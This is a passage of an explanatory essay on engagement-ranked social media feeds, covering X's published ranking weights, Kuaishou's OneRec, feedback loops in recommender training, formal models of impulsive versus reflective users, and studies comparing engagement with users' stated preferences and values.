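When the report appeared, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's main app and on Kuaishou Lite, a slimmer version. Kuaishou judged it mainly by time spent in the app, which rose by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite in live tests. A seven-day retention measure also rose. These gains are meaningful for a mature product, since Instagram launched a ranking term for a 0.066% gain in sessions. The older system was designed to increase the same kind of metric.

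A platform can also use a language model to label posts, for example by whether they are about local politics or how hostile their tone is. Older classifiers typically needed thousands of hand-labelled examples for each new question, but a language model can often start from a written description, which engineers then check against a smaller sample. The labels also don't depend on the viewer. If a million posts reach a thousand people each, the platform needs a million labels, whereas predicting each person's reaction to each post takes a billion estimates.

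### X's current ranker

X ranks posts in its feed with a *transformer*, the network design behind most language models, which learns how much attention to give each earlier element of a sequence. X states that it adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI. The ranker's sequence consists of the user's past actions, such as liking one post and replying to another. The ranker does not use the text of the posts it ranks.

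The released model receives posts as ID numbers rather than text. Machine Learning At Scale, an engineering newsletter, traced how the code converts these numbers into positions in a table of learned numbers. The ranker therefore learns about posts and authors from who reacted to them, as collaborative filtering does. A separate set of models called Grox examines the content of posts for tasks such as detecting spam and sorting posts into categories.

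To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, X uses one network to turn the user and their history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each post, then retrieves the posts whose lists match best. The transformer then estimates the probability that the user will take each action on each candidate post. X blocks it from comparing candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on which others are in the batch, and X can reuse it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, X can keep up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, which is why refreshing the feed often brings back many of the same posts.

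X published the new ranker's code on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) were unimpressed by that first release. X added a small working model in May and published far more in August, including the weights. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that the code grew to 10 to 15 times its earlier size. Outsiders still cannot confirm that the live feed runs exactly this code.

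The table below compares weights from two sources. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, lists the August weights. The other weights come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an account of the code in about early December that Mick, an X user, wrote with help from the language model Claude. The last two columns divide each weight by the weight of a like.

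| Predicted action | August | December | August, in likes | December, in likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a single weight is not very informative by itself. Mick tracked the "not interested" penalty through five values and emphasised its growth, but the penalty shrank relative to a like between August and December, because X raised the weight of a like by 42%.

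*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions of one viewer's behaviour, not counts of what other people have done. The popular claim, based on the August figures, that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore mistaken. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 points and the possible report subtracts only 0.023. According to a comment in X's code, the weights vary so widely partly because rare actions need large weights to have any influence.

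With the same predictions about the user, the new weights can change which of the two posts from the 2023 example ranks first. In August an ordinary reply had a weight of 5 and a repost 1, so the holiday photo scores 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.22 and the provocative question scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.235. With the December weight for likes and the other two unchanged, the photo leads by 0.28 to 0.25. If the user and the author follow each other, a reply has a weight of 20, and the question wins easily again.

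X describes the ranker as free of hand-engineered features and most hand-written rules, which is fair for how it predicts reactions but misleading for the feed as a whole. People at X chose the bonus for replies between mutual follows. They also chose to multiply scores by 0.75 for posts from strangers and for replies and reposts from followed accounts. Comment sections have their own rules, and Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported a change to them in July.

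On 20 October 2026, Musk announced two further changes to X's recommendation models, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. One is meant to better predict how long people will view a post, and the other to identify posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X did not explain the rollout or how much these predictions would count. Viewing time already had some influence. At the August weight of 0.004 per second, a predicted 30 seconds would add 0.12 points, as much as a 24% chance of a like, if the model outputs plain seconds.

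In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, which Mick quotes, predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's score. By early December, the system was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts in each feed. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that labelled posts were already losing points.

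### Whether a better predictor changes the objective

Making a model better at predicting what someone will click on does not change what it predicts. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, observes that a model trained on reactions learns to favour whatever draws attention. More precisely, the model learns to predict reactions and the ranking favours items predicted to draw them, but the result is the same as long as the ranking score consists of those predictions. Even if Kuaishou's model had interpreted every video perfectly, its goal could still have been to increase viewing time.

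Better prediction can make a poor objective do more harm. In the first section's three-user example, a predictor that picks one of the four posts at random gets 0.5 clicks from user 1 on average, and the user approves of the choice half the time. A perfect click predictor always picks Q, which raises clicks to 0.8 and lowers approval to 0.2. The example assumes that clicks and approval conflict. Where people click on what they value, a better predictor raises both.

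Better prediction arguably also widens the choice of objectives, because a platform can only rank by what it can estimate. For a long time, clicks were nearly all it could estimate well. YouTube needed a usable forecast of watch time before it could rank by expected watch time. Language models make many more objectives possible. They can judge whether a post is hostile or informative, help predict survey answers from a few thousand responses, and apply a request that a user types in plain language. Objectives that were once impractical to compute for every post become feasible, which may matter more in the long run than another small gain in predicting likes.

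Platforms that can afford to label posts for hostility do not necessarily do so, and the effect of a label depends on how the ranking system uses it. If a platform uses the label as an input for predicting clicks, and hostile posts get clicks, the label helps the system find hostile posts. If the platform instead subtracts points from a post's score for hostility, it has changed the ranking objective.

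X's autumn changes involve both the predictions and the objective. Predicting viewing time more accurately doesn't change the objective unless X also changes the weight on viewing time or starts to reward finished posts. Raising the weight of a like does change the objective. The bait labels would too, because two posts with the same predicted reactions would then get different scores.

The objective of a generative system is harder to see from outside. When a system ranks by a weighted sum, anyone with the code can see how much a reply counts. A model that generates the next item may have no explicit weight for each action, and its objective then depends on which events its engineers kept in the training data and on the reward they used afterwards. Two models with identical published code could therefore have different objectives, for example if one was trained on every video a person opened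 and the other only on videos the person finished.

### Training on the system's own choices

Popularity bias is one result of training on records that cover only the posts an earlier version of the system chose. These records can also distort a model's estimate of one person's tastes, because each model trains on reactions to posts the previous model chose, then chooses the posts used to train the next.

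When a system shows only the posts it expects a user to click on, it corrects its overestimates by showing more of those posts, but its underestimates can last indefinitely because it stops collecting evidence about them. Suppose a user would click on 20% of cooking posts and 20% of chess posts. The system tries ten of each and happens to get three clicks on cooking and one on chess, so it estimates 30% and 10% and shows only cooking from then on. After another hundred cooking posts and about twenty clicks, its estimate for cooking has fallen to 21%, close to the true rate, while its estimate for chess is still 10%.

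A model given only the sequence of posts a user engaged with cannot account for how often the system offered each topic. Its data contain 23 clicks on cooking and one on chess but don't show that the system offered cooking eleven times as often, so it will predict that this user has little interest in chess. Seeing cooking posts every day may also make the user keener on cooking, which would help make the prediction come true.

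Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated many rounds of this process with artificial users whose true preferences were known. Retraining on the systems' own recommendations made users' choices more alike than their preferences warranted, without making them better off. A simulation can only show that the mechanism works under its assumptions. The strength of the effect on a real platform is harder to establish because nobody has a record of users' true preferences.

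Training a new model on the same logs won't break the feedback loop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. Reading content helps with new posts, because a language model can classify them before anyone has reacted. It helps less in the chess example, where the system correctly identifies the posts as being about chess but is wrong about the user.

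Engineers can correct part of the problem by giving more weight to reactions to posts that the system was unlikely to show. If the system had a one in ten chance of showing a chess post, each reaction to that post counts ten times. This requires recording the probabilities, and the estimates become unstable when the probabilities are small. The method can't help with posts that had no chance of being shown, which is one more reason to reserve some places for posts that the model does not favour.

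X gives some new posts a small trial. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code could move one post up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen it. By December, in Mick's reading, the follower limit was 50,000, the trial lasted for a post's first two hours or 200 views, and only people who read the post's language could see it in that place. Early likes help decide which new posts get the place. The trial gives unknown authors a chance and provides fresh data for the model, but a post that people value without clicking on anything can still fail it.

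## Whether engagement reveals what a person wants

The usual defence of ranking by predicted engagement is that it gives people what they choose, an argument from revealed preference. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) identifies two assumptions behind this argument: each user has a single measure of benefit, and each user always picks the option that scores highest on it.

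1. People act on what they value.
2. The system predicts those acts accurately.
3. The more a person values an item, the more they engage with it.
4. So a feed that maximises a person's predicted engagement also maximises its value to that person.

Engagement reveals what a person wants much of the time. Someone who finishes every video about sourdough and skips every video about golf almost certainly prefers sourdough. Choosing to watch is also evidence of preference because the person could have spent that time on something else. But a ranking system searches thousands of posts for those with the highest predicted engagement, and it finds both posts that people value and posts that get engagement for some other reason. The second kind can be common at the top of the feed even if it is rare among all the posts searched.

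### Whether people act on what they value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want the bowl refilled, or may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. The host can't tell which from the amount eaten. If the guest had eaten as much salad, refilling the bowl would be a safe guess.

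People can be drawn to look at things they neither enjoy nor want more of. Drivers slow down to look at a crash, but hardly any would choose a route with more crashes. Lerman (2026) notes in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that negative information attracts more attention than positive information because ignoring a threat can be catastrophic. People on a feed pause over a frightening post in the same way, and the platform records the pause as viewing time.

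An angry reply is more ambiguous evidence of what its writer wants. The writer may regret it within the hour or be glad to have corrected a lie. Even a writer who is glad values the correction, and would probably have preferred that nobody had posted the lie.

People sometimes click on an item only to find out what it is. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, surveyed visitors to a Chinese site for software developers, and 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In a second survey, 59% said they felt frustrated or that they had wasted their time when they spent a while on something before realising it didn't interest them. Most systems still log the click as a success. When a video platform began treating such clicks and unusually short views as weaker evidence of interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67% in live tests. This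 mistake is fairly easy to correct because the viewer soon gives up on the video, whereas someone who keeps watching despite wanting to stop gives no such signal.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes an audit of Facebook that suggests how much automatic behaviour can affect rankings. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors accounted for the user's interest in what the friends had posted. A second audit found the same pattern between Hindu and Muslim friends in India. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show this pattern. The comparison is indirect because the two products differ in other ways, but time pressure also seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

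### Whether accurate prediction helps

Platforms predict behaviour well, but the argument holds only if they also predict what people value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the task to sonar. A submarine crew measures how long echoes take to return, but however many echoes it records, it needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances. A platform likewise needs an account of how wanting something leads to clicking on it, and more clicks can't replace that account. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) also locates the problem in psychology rather than technology, since the algorithms are already accurate.

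*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats engagement signals as imperfect measurements of a hidden quantity. The designer must therefore state what that quantity is, which better forecasts don't determine. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), a critique from within the field, argues that researchers keep pursuing tiny gains in accuracy that do little for users.

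Accurate prediction may even push a feed towards posts that provoke impulsive reactions. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more consistent. In an invented example, 10% of users would click on each of two posts if they saw them. For an enraging post, the model can identify those users almost exactly, so it gives them a probability near 1 and everyone else a probability near 0. For a thoughtful post it can't, so it gives everyone 0.1. If competing posts score around 0.3, only the enraging post reaches the top of anyone's feed, even though both would get the same number of clicks if shown to everyone. Lerman's argument is theoretical, but a platform could test it by comparing how well its models predict different kinds of reaction.

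### Whether more value brings more engagement

Engagement can diverge from what a person wants even when the person isn't impulsive. Someone whose router has stopped working, for example, wants a ten-second answer. A post that gives it ends the visit, while a twelve-minute video with the answer near the end keeps them much longer but is less useful. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives a similar example of a chatbot whose owner charges for each call. A student may gain from a long conversation, but an engineer with a quick question is better off with a short one. The owner earns more from long conversations with both.

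### A model with an impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues built a model that covers both overeating and needless length. They assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from the platform misreading users' behaviour rather than from greed.

A user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If not, the reflective self decides. Four numbers describe the situation:

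- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q*, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

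Until the reflective self has had enough, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each has a net value of v − W. After that, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps going. There is a probability p of at least one extra item, p² of at least two, and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) extra items, each costing W. Therefore

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

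If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table shows the results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

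As the feed becomes more moreish, the average visit grows from two items to six while its net value falls from 4 to zero, and beyond that point the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user abruptly left, which may be why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

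Two of the feeds in the table produce visits of five items. A visit to one is worth 1 and a visit to the other is worth 10, but average session length can't distinguish them.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. If an item's value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + 2p, and q stays at 0.5, the net value of a visit rises from 4 at p = 0 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5. Net value then falls, but engagement keeps growing until p reaches about 0.88, where net value is again zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only up to p = 0.5.

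Engagement and welfare can also diverge when users don't act on impulse, if longer content is less valuable per item. For example, with p = 0 and W = 1, a concise set of instructional videos with v = 5 and q = 0.5 holds the user for two items and has a net value of 8. A padded series with v = 2 and q = 0.8 holds the user for five items but has a net value of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every divergence in their model involves either greater moreishness or this combination of longer span and lower value.

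Engagement is therefore a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds a, and every v lies within b of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2b × (items viewed in the best feed for the user) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

For example, with a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a best visit of five items, the loss is at most about 1.2 on a visit worth roughly 10. A library of lectures that are similar in quality might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes friends' news with celebrity gossip and outrage probably doesn't.

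The model optimistically assumes that the reflective self correctly estimates what a visit will be worth and stays away when that value is negative. In practice, people who underestimate how long they will scroll could keep using an app that makes them worse off, so the worst outcome could be below zero.

A platform can look for signs of moreishness in behaviour other than session length. If a change makes visits longer but fewer people open the app, the content has probably become harder to stop consuming without becoming more valuable. When the app suggests a break, a user who is still interested will carry on, while one who was merely hooked may leave. Turning on autoplay should lengthen viewing most for the most moreish videos. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024) proposes using return visits to separate usefulness from impulse. Return visits are better evidence than clicks, but Zou and colleagues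 point out that people also return out of habit or because they have no alternative.

### Losses when everyone chooses well

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) leave out the impulsive self and still find that maximising engagement hurts users. In their model, a platform shows two items on each visit, and the user rationally picks the better one or leaves for something else. Most users prefer popular items, and a small minority prefer niche ones. The platform doesn't know at first which type a user is, but it can learn from their choices. Users who prefer niche items will often settle for a popular one, so a platform that maximises engagement has little reason to find out what they would have liked more.

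Users lose significant utility, which is the value they get from what they choose. A policy that accounts for utility comes close to the best possible result on both utility and engagement, and it performs best when the platform plans far ahead.

A tiny difference in engagement can come with a large loss of utility. Suppose a platform shows two items per visit and 5% of its users are niche fans. On any visit, a popular item has a 90% chance of suiting any user and provides 1 unit of utility if it does. A niche item has a 90% chance of suiting a fan, provides 10 units if it does, and never suits anyone else. Showing two popular items gives everyone a 99% chance of engaging. Replacing one of them with a niche item on the first visit lowers that chance to 90% for the majority on that visit. Nine in ten fans pick the niche item, and the platform can show them two niche items from then on, while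 everyone else goes back to two popular items. Over 100 visits, total engagement is about 0.09% lower and total utility about 40% higher than if the platform had shown only popular items.

The loss occurs because the platform counts a click on an item worth 1 the same as a click on an item worth 10. Its size depends heavily on how much the minority prefers its niche. If a niche item is worth 2 to a fan instead of 10, the gain in the example shrinks from 40% to about 4%. The result also depends on having two places, which let the platform test a niche item while still offering a popular one.

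*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models what happens when a platform measures only some of the things it cares about. In its example, the platform cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but its designers put only the first two into the ranking objective because the others are harder to measure. The model represents limited attention and screen space by capping the sum of the four squared amounts at 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. Maximising only the first two raises them to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14. Total utility in this example rises at first and falls later, so a platform could take early gains as proof that it had chosen the right objective.

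### What behaviour gets right

What people say they want is also imperfect evidence. When a platform asks people what they want in their feeds, they may describe the person they would like to be, give the answer that sounds respectable, or ask for something too vague to rank by, such as "better news". If someone asks for fewer celebrity stories and then reads every one, the request isn't necessarily better evidence of what they want than the reading. The next section covers measurements of gaps between what people say and what they do.

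*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* points out that recommenders often treat the step from two stars to three as equal to the step from four to five, even though star ratings only put items in order. Anwar and colleagues allow that ratings may also partly reflect temptation. They assume only that temptation affects ratings less than it affects choices, which seems reasonable because people usually have more time to think when they rate something.

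Impulsive pleasure can also be valuable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan stress that automatic responses are generally useful and can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations. A joke that makes someone laugh on a bad day does them some good, even if they would not have said beforehand that they wanted to see it.

Recommending only what people approve of can also fail, because they may not watch it. One of the researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* chose the nearly four-hour film "Lawrence of Arabia" as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

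In the paper's model, each item has an *enrichment* value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a *temptation* value, which is its immediate appeal. Users choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose a user weights enrichment at 0.4 and temptation at 0.6, and can always scroll through another app instead.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | **9** | 2 | 4.8 |
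| Good comedy | 6 | 6 | **6.0** |
| Scrolling elsewhere | 1 | **8** | 5.2 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user scrolls elsewhere and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the comedy, the user watches it and gets 6. Even a platform that aims for enrichment therefore needs to predict behaviour. Predicted engagement is useful here as an estimate of what a person will accept, but that doesn't make it the right thing to maximise. Anwar and colleagues think their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than social networks, where showing someone a short post almost guarantees that they consume it.

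### Whether correcting for impulse is paternalistic

Overriding what people do also raises the question of who decides what is good for them. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume rather than show that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. A nurse who watches two hours of reality television after a night shift may have made a good choice. A platform that replaced the shows with documentaries would be imposing its own taste. A company may also define well-being in ways that suit its business.

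*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) treats the dispute as one about errors, defined as differences between what a person chooses and what the same person would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. The argument from revealed preference depends on errors being zero or too small to matter. A nudge, such as enrolling workers in a pension by default, works on the assumption that people mostly err in the same direction, although someone facing eviction may need to save less. A standard recommender relies on errors averaging out among similar people in similar situations. They don't average out if, for example, most people who open a bag of chips eat too many. More data would then only give a more precise estimate of the mistaken choice.

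One reply to the charge of paternalism is that no neutral feed exists. Every way of arranging options influences what people choose, and a platform that ranks by clicks already favors the preferences people show when they click over others they may hold. This doesn't justify any particular correction, but it does mean there is no special reason to treat engagement as the default.

Another reply is that the user's own judgment can be the standard. Ludwig and colleagues borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls for the choice a person would make after full consideration. They suggest testing for it by giving a small random sample of users new information or a different framing and seeing whether their choices change. If the nurse still wants reality television, the platform should show it. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that the test is imperfect, and a choice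 made out of stubborn habit could also stay the same.

A defender of engagement can answer that users can already train their feeds by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali analysed how much foresight this takes, in a model where the reflective self decides whether to open an item and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for 10 minutes on average and a more rewarding one holds them for 4. A system that maximises viewing time will favour the rewarding video only if the user opens the tempting one less than 40% of the time. Each time they refuse it, they give up some enjoyment now for a better feed later.

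Only users who look far enough ahead find that worthwhile, and the rest get the feed that suits the platform's objective. In Shirali's model, even a signal that takes only a little effort, such as an extra click to register disinterest, greatly reduces the foresight users need. A button for this also avoids much of the paternalism problem, because the user decides which impulses the feed should ignore.

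## How engagement compares with what users say they want

Researchers can measure the gap between what people engage with and what they approve of on reflection by taking the posts an engagement-ranked feed picked for someone, mixing in other posts that person could have seen, and asking which ones they want. Most of this work has been on Twitter, now X. The gap there is small on average but larger for political posts, and replies may be a big part of the reason.

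### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension copied the first ten posts of each user's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then read the posts from both feeds, mixed in random order. For each post, they reported the author's mood, their own mood, any political slant, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

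The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means that the engagement feed scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 |
| Partisanship of the post | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | 0.08 |
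| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts (all posts) | **0.06** |
| Wanting to see such posts (political posts only) | **−0.18** |

The standard deviation here describes how much users' averages for the chronological feed differ from one another. The raw figures in Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint are easier to picture. If "yes, I want posts like this" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the overall gain is equivalent to about 2 posts in 100 moving from "indifferent" to "yes", and the loss on political posts to 6 or 7 in 100 moving from "yes" to "indifferent". The share of posts hostile to the other political side rose from 8.5% to 11.6%. Most posts in both feeds showed no anger.

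Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the engagement feed than on the chronological one. But the engagement feed, which predicts each user's reactions, was barely better at finding posts they wanted than sorting by time.

Participants rated political posts in the chronological feed about as highly as posts of any kind (0.52 against 0.51), so the political result doesn't reflect a general distaste for politics. They gave lower ratings to the political posts that the engagement feed selected, whose authors were angrier by 0.75 standard deviations. Since the overall rating still went up, the engagement feed must have done better than the chronological feed on non-political posts. This is roughly what the theory of divided selves would predict, because engagement should be most misleading where posts provoke people.

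The engagement feed left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test feeds for retention.

The participants were crowd workers willing to install software that read their feeds. They were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, against 33%), and more than three-quarters leaned left. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants both felt worse about the other side after reading the engagement feed's posts, so the political skew probably doesn't explain that result. A gain as small as 0.06 could easily disappear or double in a more typical sample. Participants also rated about twenty posts one by one in a half-hour survey, which is more deliberate than scrolling.

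### A feed built from the posts people asked for

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. For each user, they pooled the posts from both feeds, about twenty in all, and kept the ten the user most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. These posts expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement feed, and they were less partisan and less hostile.

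A feed can become more pleasant for its readers without becoming fairer to the people they disagree with. Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer posts by the reader's political opponents. The simulated feed did not differ significantly from the engagement feed in how its posts made readers feel about either side.

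This complicates the idea that bias in feeds comes from impulse. In the Facebook audits described in the previous section, automatic behaviour seemed to push down posts by friends of another race or religion. Here, asking people for a considered judgment moved the feed further towards their own political group, so they seem to want posts from that group on reflection as well as on impulse.

The simulation has a large random element. The answers averaged about 0.5, so at least half of them must have been "yes". The typical user therefore approved of about ten or more of the twenty posts, and for many users the simulated feed was close to a random draw from posts they had approved of. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts rather than at random, hostility towards the other side fell a lot, and readers didn't see more of their own side than in the real feeds. The number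 of ties probably allowed this small change to have a large effect. The change also asks fairly little of users, since it only chooses between posts they rated equally, though the preference for civility comes from the designer.

The simulation used only twenty posts, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. The roughly 1,700 candidates that X's current system gathers may include many civil posts from political opponents that a user would be glad to see. The simulation shows what people drop from a feed they already have, which is weaker evidence of what a platform would find if it looked from the start for posts that users approve of.

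### Stated values and the posts X amplifies

People can also say what they value in general, without rating any posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared such answers with X's feed in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They described participants' values using a standard list of 19 developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition and hedonism. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, and a regression to estimate which values made a post by a followed account more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

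The team then compared orderings of the 19 values using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values common in posts from accounts they followed, and of −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. X tended to promote posts about security, tradition and following rules, and to hold back posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature.

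A correlation of −0.15 is weak. If two rankings of 19 values are unrelated, a value's positions in them typically differ by about 7.7 places. The typical difference is 8.3 places at a correlation of −0.15 and 6.5 at 0.30. X's algorithm was therefore a slightly worse guide to users' values than a random order would be. But it selected from posts that were already fairly close to those values, so the resulting feed could still match a user's values overall, though less well than posts from the accounts they follow. The analysis leaves out posts from strangers, which make up much of a For You feed and might match users' values better or worse.

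Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* when they reranked feeds according to values that users chose. On average, the new order was almost unrelated to the engagement order. The average correlation was 0.06 on a measure that compares posts two at a time, which means the two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time. Correlations in individual cases ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so some people's feeds already matched their chosen values quite well.

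In Epstein and colleagues' data, the mismatch was mostly among Democrats, at −0.23 compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the Republican figure was slightly above zero. Users noticed the difference between the parties but underestimated the mismatch. Democrats and Republicans both believed that the algorithm favoured their values at least a little.

An earlier audit seems to conflict with Epstein and colleagues' result. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter amplified posts by far-left friends to far-left users by about 22%, but that group had only 51 people, and the margin of error ran from 5% to 43%. Both results can also be true, because the earlier audit classified accounts by their politics, while Epstein and colleagues classified individual posts by the values they expressed. An algorithm can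 favour accounts on a user's side while picking their angriest posts.

### The part played by replies

Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did for 24 hours to find out where the mismatch came from. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, which suggests that Democrats often replied to posts they objected to.

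Most engagement in the paper's data was with posts that fitted people's values, and only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies. These figures don't support the claim in Stanford's press coverage of the paper, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, that disagreement draws more engagement than agreement does.

Such a small share could still matter, because Twitter's 2023 weights made a reply worth 27 likes. If 7 of every 100 actions are replies and the other 93 count as likes, replies contribute 189 of the 282 points, or about two-thirds. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and the system learns that they reply to such posts and shows them more.

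The study is observational, as Epstein told 404 Media for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), so it can't establish that the loop exists. Nobody changed the weight on replies for only some users to see whether their feeds diverged from the others'. The behavioural data are also thin, with 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the contrast between the parties is based on about 65 replies.

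The partisan gap has at least one other possible explanation. Posts that drew a lot of engagement from X users overall expressed values closer to those of Republicans. A ranker that uses a post's popularity to predict individual reactions could show Democrats those posts even if Democrats never replied to anything.

The best evidence for the loop may be the response from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote on 18 August 2026 that the finding was "no longer true". In the same post, reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Bier had access to far more data than 65 replies. X had not formally responded.

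Bier's account of the remedy is harder to accept as it stands. Bier said that X gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The timing fits, since Moon quotes Bier's 13 July post announcing more visibility among people who follow each other. But *X published the real rules of reach* lists August weights of 20 for replies between mutual follows and 5 for ordinary replies. If this is the boost Bier meant, it added 15 points and made such replies worth four times as much, not fifteen times.

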